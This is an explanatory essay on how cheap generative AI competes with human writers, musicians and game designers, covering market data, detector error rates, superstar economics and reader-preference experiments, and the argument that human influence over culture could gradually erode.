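# AI competition with human creators and the loss of human influence over culture

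## How competition could cost people their influence over culture

Generative AI produces text, images, music or video on request. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it has brought the cost of producing a novel, an illustration or a song close to zero, and people have used it to make many of all three. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted roughly 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month on Amazon until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

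Most public debate about AI competition with human creators is about whether writers, illustrators and musicians can still earn a living, and what AI companies owe them under copyright. A wider worry is about who shapes culture, meaning the stories, styles, customs and values that people pass on to one another. People have always had some influence over culture because they made it themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary competition could weaken that influence. The title refers to a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in running them.

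### The argument for culture

The argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, in which a cultural variant is an idea, style, practice or value that spreads when people copy it and dies out when they stop. Variants compete because nobody can remember, perform or believe everything. A variant can outcompete others without benefiting anyone. Foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries. But every variant has needed people to carry it, so any that ruined its carriers quickly enough died out. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing AI's cultural effects, calls this dependence "a weak but real guardrail".

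AI systems can now do part of the work of passing on culture. One program writes a story, another ranks it for readers, and a third is trained on it. Sahoo's example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their accounts were the kind of text on which companies train later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. People still did most of the spreading, by provoking Sydney and publishing the results, so the case shows a cultural variant passing only partly through machines.

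On this account, people steer culture in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, campaign, set school reading lists and choose what to buy. They also do so through implicit alignment, the tendency of a social system to serve people because it cannot run without their work and participation. A publisher, for example, has needed hundreds of writers, editors and translators, who each brought their own experience to the job and could refuse a project they found vile. This dependence is a safeguard that nobody designed. If software does the work instead, the safeguard disappears and only the deliberate controls remain. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about whether those controls, especially consumer choice, are strong enough alone.

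The most obvious reason people might hand culture over to AI is cost, but Kulveit and colleagues give three more that are particular to culture. First, AI systems offer social resources, such as attention, patience and company, that people find hard to get from one another. Second, societies lack cultural antibodies, the habits of suspicion and restraint that people develop after seeing what a new influence can do, and AI may change faster than such habits can form. Third, because of network effects, the more of a person's friends, colleagues and competitors use AI to write, make things and talk, the more that person loses by not using it. The lay summary of the argument's conference version, *Position*, adds that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose their place to those who give in.

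People could lose influence over culture even if every AI system does what its user wants. Suppose a small publisher asks a model for forty romance novels and gets forty competent ones. Readers buy some of them because they are cheap and there are always more. The bookshop's software promotes what sells, as its owners intended, and a novelist who needed a year to write one book takes other work. *Position* holds that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome.

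*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people working alone will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If the teams' work expresses different values and the teams win because they are quicker, culture could drift toward those values even though every work is still credited to a person.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while still doing well. They compare this to Indigenous cultures inside a larger society, which survive and may even flourish in some respects, but have little influence on the direction of the dominant culture. The history behind this comparison is much harsher than the word "relative" suggests, since many Indigenous peoples also lost land, languages and lives. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to benefit from culture or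 to take part in it at all. Culture's reduced dependence on people matters most here, because a cultural variant that no longer needs healthy human hosts can keep spreading while it harms them.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claims that creators lose income, that people make less of our culture, and that people lose influence over values are separate, and evidence for one may not support the others. Writers on AI and culture often move from one to the next as if they were the same claim.

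Creators can lose income through displacement, when buyers, audiences or clients choose an AI-made substitute over their work. They can also lose it through dilution, when the number of works grows faster than the money or attention available, so each work earns less on average. If readers spend $1,000 on 100 books, the average book earns $10. If the number of books then grows to 400 and spending stays the same, the average falls to $2.50, even if no reader has come to prefer AI-written books. The same would happen if the 300 extra books were novels by human amateurs. So a fall in authors' earnings does not show that people are writing a smaller share of what others read.

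The human share of a catalogue can fall even if human authors publish as many books as before. Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI in more than half of the books released in 2025, but the number of human-written books stayed stable, so the AI books increased the total.

Influence over values is even less directly tied to creators' earnings. Sahoo distinguishes AI's displacement of people in production, in selection (which works reach whom) and in participation, meaning the conversations in which people form and test their beliefs. Recommendation software and AI companions could take over selection and participation even if human authors kept their current income. But most people have never earned anything from culture, and they influence it through conversation, worship, raising children and what they pay for. This is one reason critics doubt that displacing creators would disempower people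 in general.

Claims about influence are hard to test. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing because culture shapes what people want, so a population whose wants had drifted under AI influence might report being perfectly happy. This is a fair warning against relying on satisfaction surveys, but it also makes the claim of disempowerment hard to refute, because both contentment and discontent can be read as symptoms.

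What helps is a measure that does not depend on how people feel. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the human share of widely consumed content. Sahoo builds this out into an index for each country or region:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of attention to widely consumed works that goes to works people primarily created. Selection is the share of distribution decisions that people make. Participation reflects how much of cultural life goes on between humans, and diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of human work. The weights add up to one, and citizens' assemblies would help set them. The separate scores look more useful than their weighted sum, which can hide a lot. With equal weights, halving the production score from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the index by only 0.1. The selection score would also have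 dropped years before generative AI arrived, when platforms handed their rankings to software.

### The chain, link by link

Cheap production could lead to people losing influence over culture in six steps. If any one of them did not occur, competition with creators would not lead to cultural disempowerment, though something else, such as AI companionship, still could.

| Link | What would support it | What would weaken it |
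|---|---|---|
| AI makes works cheap, and many more appear | Releases rise where and when detected AI use rises | Releases grow just as fast where creators use little AI |
| Audiences choose AI-made works | People buy, replay or finish them, whether or not they know the origin | The works sit unopened, bots account for the plays, or buyers turn away on learning the origin |
| Human creators' income falls | Earnings per human-made work drop most where AI works are most common | Earnings drop equally where AI works are rare, or spending grows enough to cover the newcomers |
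| Recommender systems enlarge the effect | Small early leads for AI works turn into large ones, and new human work becomes harder to find | Changing the ranking rules barely alters what people consume |
| The content of culture changes | Widely consumed works grow more alike, or shift towards the habits and values of the models | Variety holds up, or people use AI to say more varied things |
| People lose influence over values | Large groups object to the change and cannot alter what companies make, promote or teach | Audiences, movements and laws still redirect culture when people want them to |

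The early links are much easier to test than the late ones, because there are records of sales, royalties and rankings but none of influence over values. Strong evidence about books or songs is therefore not a reason to be confident in the links at the bottom of the table.

### How researchers measure the AI share of a market

Several of these tests depend on knowing how much of a market is AI-made, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask the makers. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content, which it defines as text, images or translations created by an AI tool, even if the author edited them heavily afterwards. Authors need not declare AI-assisted work, and Amazon does not show the declarations to buyers. Amazon's definition of "AI-generated" is also broader than the common one, which covers only works that AI made wholly or almost wholly. Works that a person made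 using AI for part of the job are commonly called AI-assisted.

Researchers therefore use detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of machine writing or machine-made sound. Some measure how predictable a text is, while others learn the difference from labelled examples. Their results can be misleading. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks whether an instructor should read "98% AI-generated" as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks machine-made.

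Detectors also make two kinds of error. A false positive flags human work as AI, and a false negative misses AI work. The measured share mixes the two:

measured share = (true share × detection rate) + (human share × false-positive rate)

In a hypothetical market where 5% of works are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of human works would report an AI share of 9.25%, nearly double the true figure. About half of the works it flagged would be human. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share, but the rates are hard to find because they change with the kind of text. Schnell describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Current detectors do far better. The version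 of the Pangram detector used in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a false-positive rate of 0.04% in a test on texts from 15 domains.

Writing from before ChatGPT offers a good check on AI detectors, since almost anything they flag there is a mistake. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used web pages from before 2022, along with texts of known origin, to correct the output of two detectors. They estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Reimers and Waldfogel had a cruder check that needs no detector. Monthly releases have risen from about 100,000 to 300,000 since 2022, so if AI accounts for all of that growth, its share of current releases is two-thirds. The share they detected as AI-generated passed 60% during 2025,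 which is close to that estimate.

Corrections of this sort work for large sets of texts but not for a single work. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the detector's error rate can't establish whether that is true.

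Some books mix human and AI text, so estimates of AI's share depend on how much AI text a book must contain to count. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews through a detector and counted a book as AI unless the result was fully human. Only about 5% of their books came out as mixed, but a short preview cannot reveal AI text later in the book. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels through Pangram, which labels each stretch of a book separately. They found no AI text in 62.9% of the books, up to a quarter of the text flagged in 17.1%, and more than a quarter in 20%. The AI share of that market is thus 20% or 37%, depending on whether light use counts. Requiring a human book to have no flagged text also makes false positives more likely. If a novel has 200 stretches and the 0.04% error rate applies to each independently, about 8% of wholly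 human novels would have at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, for essays from before ChatGPT, counting "mixed" results as AI and accepting less certain ones raised one detector's false-positive rate about tenfold.

The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. AI's share can be measured among works on offer, in consumption (sales, plays or reading) or in revenue. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue. Even the 20% figure leaves out the least successful books, because the researchers excluded titles that had never ranked above about 1.5 millionth in Amazon sales. On the web, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier of sites and on 11.6% in the most central tier, so a count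 of pages is a poor guide to how much AI text people read.

The gap between AI's share of new work and its share of the audience is widest in music. Wendel reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of the tracks delivered to Deezer on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, Wendel reports, typically generated by uploaders seeking royalties. Deezer does not pay for the manipulated streams it detects. If 85% of all streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, genuine listening to them would make up less than 0.5% of Deezer's total streams. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so a service without that rule might well see more listening.

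Listeners may not be able to say how much AI-generated music they have. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026), 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% brought at least one such track. These were different groups of people, and a single track in a large library was enough to count, but most of those who had the music probably did not know it.

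## Why a few works take most of the market

AI-generated tracks get only a small share of plays on Deezer, but most human work gets little attention too. Books, films and music sell in winner-take-all markets, where a few works or people earn most of the money and small differences between them lead to large differences in reward. The harm AI works could do to human creators therefore depends less on how many there are than on whether any reach the top and what happens to the people who never got there. Economists have argued since the 1980s about why these markets are so unequal, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

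### Small gaps in quality, large gaps in income

Sherwin Rosen opened the debate in 1981 with *The Economics of Superstars*. His argument, as Schulze explains it in *Superstars*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, starts with people preferring one excellent performance to several middling ones. A string of mediocre singers, Rosen wrote, "does not add up to a single outstanding performance", and most patients would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives. That preference alone makes pay unequal, but it takes copying to explain fortunes. A concert hall holds only so many people, which leaves an audience for the second-best singer, while recordings let the best singer serve everyone.

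Suppose a listener would pay $11 to hear singer A and $10 to hear singer B. If each fills a 1,000-seat hall, A takes $11,000 and B takes $10,000. Now suppose both offer recordings to ten million such listeners, and copies cost nothing to make. B can cut the price almost to zero, and A will still win every buyer by charging just under $1 more. A earns nearly $10 million and B earns nothing, although listeners value A only 10% more.

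The top singer's income here depends on how much better she is than the next-best. Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that if several singers were equally good, one of them would still serve the whole market, but competition would keep her poor. If she were far better than the rest, she would usually earn the most by charging a high price to a fraction of listeners. To be both hugely popular and hugely rich, a star needs a lead that is neither too small nor too large.

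In Rosen's market, an AI-made song that is worse than the best human song takes nothing from the star, however cheap it is. One that is almost as good forces the star to charge less but wins no listeners. Neither result applies neatly to streaming, where subscribers pay the same whatever they play. Even outside streaming, low prices may win fewer customers for AI works than they would for furniture, because the price of a cultural work generally has little to do with its quality, as Salganik and Watts (2009) note in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

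Schulze adds that there are many more stars than Rosen's model allows, because tastes differ and people like variety. The market is probably more like hundreds of small contests, one for each kind of thriller or dance music. AI works would then have their best chance where no human is far ahead.

### Stars who are no better than the rest

Moshe Adler doubts that stars need to be more talented than other artists. In the theory he first published in 1985, people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her. They learn by listening, by talking with friends and by reading about her. Talking and reading are easier if she is already popular, so everyone has a reason to pick the artist others pick. If listeners at first choose at random among ten equally talented singers, one may by luck get a few more fans. That makes her slightly more rewarding to follow, so other listeners switch to her.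 Artists also try to create such a lead themselves. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

In this market, an equally talented newcomer cannot win over the star's audience even by charging less, because fans who switched would lose what they share with other fans. Producers of cheap AI fiction would face the same barrier. But the barrier would protect an AI-made band just as well once people had started talking about the band.

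In Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model, which Adler and Schulze both describe, established performers have a different source of protection. Many performers enter the market, those with bad reviews leave, and audiences pay more for those who remain because they are a safer choice. A newcomer can charge only what an average unknown performer is worth to audiences. If AI works lower that average and audiences cannot tell which unknowns are human, human beginners become a worse bet even if their own work is no worse, while established performers lose nothing.

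Testing these theories is hard because nobody agrees on how to measure talent. William Hamlen measured it by the harmonic richness of 115 singers' voices. Singers with better voices sold more records, but the differences in their rewards were proportionally smaller than the differences in their voices, which is the opposite of what Rosen's theory requires. Schulze objects that a rock singer's talent is only partly in the voice, and cites Bob Dylan as one example. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox instead counted gold records from 1958 to 1989. Their counts fit a formula in which half of the performers with any gold record have exactly one, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three. A pure snowball process, with no differences in talent, would produce the same pattern, but Schulze points out that differences in quality combined with varied tastes might too.

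The Queen Elizabeth piano competition is a neater test of luck, because the organisers draw the order of playing at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affected the pianists' results, and that pianists who did well were more successful afterwards. Some of their later success therefore came from luck in the draw.

### Too many contestants

Large prizes attract many people who will never win them. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that this is wasteful. Suppose one novelist in a genre will earn $1 million and the others nothing, while any of them could earn $50,000 in another job. If everyone has the same chance, people will keep entering until there are 20 novelists, since a 5% chance of $1 million is worth $50,000. The 20 have then given up $1 million in ordinary pay to compete for $1 million. If readers would have been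 nearly as happy with the best of five novels, most of that effort was wasted. Frank and Cook wanted governments to limit what artists can earn, to make stardom less tempting. Rosen replied in a 1996 review that people with poor odds find out quickly and quit.

If AI-written novels start winning the $1 million prize half the time, the human contestants are competing for an expected $500,000, which is enough to keep only ten of the twenty at $50,000 each. Those ten earn as much on average as before, so a survey of working novelists would show no loss of income, even though half the original contestants had left.

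In practice, many artists would stay in the profession for less money because they enjoy the work itself, a benefit economists call psychic income. Competition from AI might therefore reduce artists' pay more than their numbers. Adler argues that this enjoyment makes displacement more harmful than it looks. When an artist loses sales, someone else gains them, but nobody gains the satisfaction she loses if she stops making art.

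### The Music Lab experiment

The best evidence on luck and quality comes from an experiment in which researchers ran the same market several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Most participants came from a site popular with American teenagers.

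Visitors in an independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, zero downloads and the same kind of listener, so each repeated the same process from the start. Each world had about 700 people, and the independent group had about 1,400. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

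The researchers ran two versions of this experiment. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts report that in the first version, people had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

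Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means every song has the same share of downloads and 1 means one song has them all. The eight worlds scored between 0.28 and 0.42 with the random order and between 0.45 and 0.56 with the sorted list. The independent group in the second experiment scored 0.19. The songs and the kind of listener were the same throughout the second experiment, so most of the inequality in its worlds came from the download counts and the sorting.

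Success also became harder to predict. A song could do well in one world and badly in another, although Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well. Sorting the list increased the average difference between worlds by about half, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Quality seems to have limited how well a song could do, and the rest was luck, so Rosen and Adler were each partly right.

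Luck mattered less when people listened to more songs. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, songs' success was similarly unequal but varied less between worlds. Participants who could see download counts played an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment, and Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. Luck should matter more in a catalogue that grows by tens of thousands of tracks a day, because each listener can try only a tiny part of it.

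False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking, and most songs, though not all, became about as popular as their false ranks suggested. This gives anyone who can fake early interest in a work, for example with bots, a reason to do so.

The experiment leaves out much of a real market. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger where there is marketing and press coverage. The experiment could not test the effect of price because the songs were free, and it included only songs made by people. Its sorted list was also much simpler than the ranking software that platforms now use.

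### Each new work as a draw

If nobody can tell which works will succeed, the number of works made matters. Salganik and Watts collect examples of how badly professionals guess. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the debut of the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. By one estimate, the major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign.

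Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, worked out what this means for audiences. Suppose musicians have 300 songs ready, nine of which would become hits, and labels can afford to release 100. If labels could predict perfectly, they would release all nine hits, and releasing the other 200 songs would add only minor songs for small audiences, which economists call the long-tail benefit. If labels were guessing, they would release about three of the hits, and the other six would never reach the public. Releasing everything would then triple the number of hits. Real labels predict better than chance, but not perfectly.

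Something like this experiment took place when digital technology helped triple the number of new music products between 2000 and 2008. In an early version of their paper, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the gain to listeners was more than fifteen times the usual long-tail benefit. In the 2018 version, they say only that it was substantially larger. The exact figure depends on how well one thinks labels can forecast, but if they forecast poorly, it is hard to dispute that the gain was larger than the usual long-tail benefit.

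Frank and Cook saw extra contestants as waste, but here the extra contestants supply many of the hits. Both can be true, because listeners benefit from the hits while the musicians who fail are worse off. If listeners spend no more than before, the extra hits also reduce what other songs earn.

### Ten times as many works at half the appeal

AI makes it possible to produce far more works, though with lower average appeal. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin call this "shots on goal". A bad shooter can outscore a good one by shooting often enough. Whether AI would outperform human creators this way depends on how common extreme successes are.

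Creative success usually has a heavy tail, which means that very large successes are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, cite studies that found this in film revenue, citations of academic papers and attention to artworks. The standard formula for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

share of works with appeal above x = (s / x)ᵃ

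The scale s is the appeal of the weakest work, and the tail index a sets how quickly works become rarer as appeal increases. One work in 100 has more than ten times the minimum appeal when a = 2, but only one in 10,000 does when a = 4, so a smaller index means a heavier tail.

Suppose people make N works with scale s, and AI makes 10N works with half that scale. A hit is any work with appeal above some high bar x. People then have N × (s / x)ᵃ hits on average, and AI has 10N × (s / 2x)ᵃ. Dividing the AI number by the human one gives:

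AI hits per human hit = 10 × 0.5ᵃ

With a = 2, AI makes 2.5 hits for every human hit, or about 71% of all hits. With a = 4, it makes 0.625 for every human hit, or about 38% of the total. AI and humans make equal numbers of hits when a is about 3.3. When a is low, the tail is heavy and enormous successes are more common. Halving the appeal of every work then removes a much smaller share of hits, so making ten times as many works more than makes up for the loss.

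The formula no longer contains the bar x, so with equal tails AI's advantage is the same for minor hits and for the biggest book of the decade. If AI's tail is thinner, its advantage falls as the bar rises. With a = 2 for people and a = 3 for AI, the number of AI hits per human hit is 1.25 divided by the height of the bar in multiples of s.

| Tail index | Bar at the weakest human work | Bar ten times higher | Bar 100 times higher |
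|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 for both | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 for people, 3 for AI | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |

In the bottom row, AI still makes more of the works that clear the lowest bar, but people make 80 times as many of the works that clear the highest. AI would have to make 800 works for every human work to equal the human count at the highest bar.

Other distributions can give the same reversal. According to Benzell and Fradkin, the theory in the first version of Reimers and Waldfogel's book study used a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. If AI makes ten times as many works as humans, with the same spread but an average one standard deviation lower, it makes 1.4 hits for every human hit when a hit is a work at least one standard deviation above the human average. The ratio falls to 0.6 when the threshold is two standard deviations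 and 0.2 when it is three.

Nobody knows the right numbers yet. The formula that fits Chung and Cox's gold records has a tail index of 1, which would give AI five hits for every human hit, but it describes performers' careers, not single songs. Ten AI works per human work is also well above the roughly two to one in today's book market. At that lower ratio, if AI works had half the appeal of human works and equal tails, AI would have one hit per human hit with a tail index of 1 and half a hit with a tail index of 2.

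Benzell and Fradkin suspect that human writing has a heavy tail and AI writing may not, because language models lean towards the most likely next word and so towards the typical book. They also note that the first version of the book study found no effect on the top 100 titles in the categories where AI use had grown most. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) quotes the later finding that most AI books have very little readership and a modest share have some. This shows that average readership is low, but it doesn't settle how AI books do at the extreme top of the market.

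However, Liang and Lu cite Lutes's argument that people who use AI as a tool may produce more varied work, including more extreme successes. A novelist who picks the best of fifty AI-written openings is using AI quite differently from a firm that publishes all fifty. If Adler is right about luck, an ordinary AI work could also become a hit.

### Who would lose

If shared knowledge and track records protect famous creators, AI works would probably replace competent human work that few people follow closely, such as background music or the ninth book in a series. Beginners would also struggle to get noticed. Human stars would still make the works that most people know, so human influence over shared culture might seem strong for years. But stars start as beginners, so a shortage of beginners would eventually lead to a shortage of stars, which would become noticeable only when the present ones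 retire.

If human and AI works both have heavy tails, and there are far more AI works, some of the biggest hits would instead be made by AI. Human stars would lose places on the charts, and some of the stories and songs that everyone knows would have no human author. The loss of influence would be more direct and easier to notice.

Money could also concentrate among the owners of models and catalogues without any AI work becoming famous. Suppose one work in 10,000 becomes a hit. A novelist who finishes a book a year for 40 years has about a 0.4% chance of writing a hit, while a firm that generates 100,000 books a year can expect ten hits annually without knowing in advance which books they will be. If other firms can rent the same model, they will copy the business until it is no longer profitable, and the money will go to whoever owns something scarce, such as the model, the shop or a catalogue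 that people already love.

It is uncertain how many different AI models will be in use. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market in which platforms choose AI models and users choose platforms. All the platforms may settle on one model, especially if one type of user makes up most of the market. In one example, a new model that served every type of user well replaced two specialised ones, and users ended up slightly worse off. But several models can survive if each serves a different group well.

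Liang and Lu ask whether a model could have produced a given output without a particular human work in its training data. They prove that if the distribution of human creations has light tails, almost any output eventually becomes possible without any given work. If the tails are heavy, some works can remain irreplaceable. Owners of those works would have bargaining power if the law adopted such a test, while owners of more typical works would have very little.

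These outcomes can occur together, but they would leave different marks in the data.

| Outcome | Sales of human-made works | Sales of AI-made works | Who earns the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed middle | Steady at the top, falling in the middle and for debuts | Mostly in the middle and lower ranks | Established creators keep their share |
| AI hits at the top | Falling at the top as well | A growing share of the top 100 | Whoever releases the hits |
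| Concentration among owners | May fall at any rank | Small for each work but large in total | A few firms, across many titles and names |

To tell them apart, researchers would need to know each work's origin, owner and revenue over several years. Average earnings could hide losses among middle earners, and figures for single titles would not show that one firm was publishing under hundreds of pen names. Counts of how many artists earn more than a given sum, such as those Spotify publishes, are more useful, especially if they separate newcomers from established acts. Researchers also need to count the people who stop releasing work because, as with the novelists competing for one prize, those who remain may earn as much as before.

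The top of the market is the hardest part to interpret because it contains so few works. A single AI-made number one could be a fluke, just as the same song could succeed with one group of listeners in the Music Lab experiment and fail with another. Outside the laboratory, genres and countries are the closest equivalent to those separate groups, so repeated AI hits across many of them would be much stronger evidence that the success wasn't luck.

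## Whether audiences choose AI-made works

An AI-made work can become a hit only if people choose it, and there are two common reasons to expect that they won't. One is that people know better than AI systems what other people will enjoy. The other is that audiences want a human maker for its own sake, and would turn down an equally good work if they knew an AI had made it. If either is right, human creators could keep their role in culture no matter how cheap AI works become.

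### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested both ideas in a market where people spent real money. They ran three studies with 1,025 participants in the United States. In the first, 296 people each designed three small computer games with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code on request. Each game began as a plain version of something like Tetris or Pong. The designer asked for changes in three rounds of messages, trying each version before asking for more. The researchers also had a language model design games alone. They gave it a plain game and told it to make the game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". The model sent one message to the same coding agent and could not test or revise the result.

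The participants then became customers. After trying a game, they stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price. Customers whose limit was above that price paid it and played the game, while the rest kept their money and played the plain version. Customers had reason to answer honestly, because overstating their limit could make them pay too much and understating it could make them miss a game they wanted. The designer earned the customer's stated limit.

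Customers would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateur participants' games. In the second study, 180 people with creative jobs designed games in the same way, and in the third, 549 new customers valued games by the AI, the amateurs and the professionals. They also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.31 for the amateurs in the first study. However, only 51 of the professionals worked in video games, and the others were graphic designers and content creators.

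Conlon and Schwardmann did not find a few human games that beat everything the AI made, as there might have been if exceptional games were more common among the human ones. The AI was ahead at almost every level from poor games to good ones. But nobody could offer more than $1, and the comparison stopped at the 90th percentile, so a rare masterpiece would hardly have shown up in the results.

Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative, possibly because its directions contained more ideas. Its single message averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over three messages and the amateurs wrote 60. Someone who works on a game for months will have more ideas than fit into 89 words, so part of the gap may come from how little time people had. The coding agent also built every game, so the contest tested only who gave better directions,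 not skills such as drawing or singing.

Before watching the AI work, amateur designers predicted that its games would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. After reading the AI's idea, but before playing its game, they expected it to fetch more than their own. Designers who had watched the AI then made games that customers found more fun and more creative, though still worth less than the AI's. These designers took slightly less pride in their games.

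To test for a preference for human work, the researchers told some customers whether a human or the AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Across the studies, customers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so customers may have had a small preference for human designers. Those who had to guess could barely tell the games apart, giving the AI's games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and the human games 58.2%. Those who were told remembered correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had not overlooked the information. Telling customers that their money would go to the designer also made no difference.

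Conlon and Schwardmann expect these results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but they are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. The customers in their study played for about a minute, paid less than a dollar and knew nothing about the designers except that they were other participants. Familiarity with a particular maker might lead people to prefer that maker's work, even if a label does not.

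### AI against trained writers

Fiction is closer to a superstar market, and the evidence on which writing readers prefer depends on who is judging. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers trained at top American creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and the models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which.

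*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how readers judged human and AI writing. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human excerpts 82.7% of the time, while general readers with a college education leaned towards the AI's. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works, the trained readers chose the AI's excerpt as better written about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. In interviews afterwards, some of the expert writers doubted their own sense of what good writing is.

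Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. This excludes the human work of turning raw output into a coherent novel. An imitation task also favours a model that has trained on everything an author published, and it is weak evidence of how the writers would do in their own voices. But the models were from 2024, so today's would probably do at least as well.

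Readers without special training chose similarly in a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred AI-written passages to ones by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. FlowingData (2026) objects that the passages were too short to need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. The same objection applies to the 450-word excerpts. Readers buy novels for plots and characters that hold up over hundreds of pages, and neither comparison tested those.

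### What listeners say they want

People who answer surveys claim a strong preference for human work, even if customers in the games market had little. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries about AI music in 2025 and again in 2026. Wendel reports that in 2025, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. In 2026, 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well, and 41% of streaming users wanted a filter. Americans had become much more negative. Wendel reports that only 37% of them called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 percentage points in a year.

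Deezer commissioned the first survey and, according to *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026), the second. It has a commercial interest in the answers because it promotes itself as the service that labels AI music and, as Wendel notes, licenses its detection software to other companies. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but respondents could agree that music should have labels without giving anything up.

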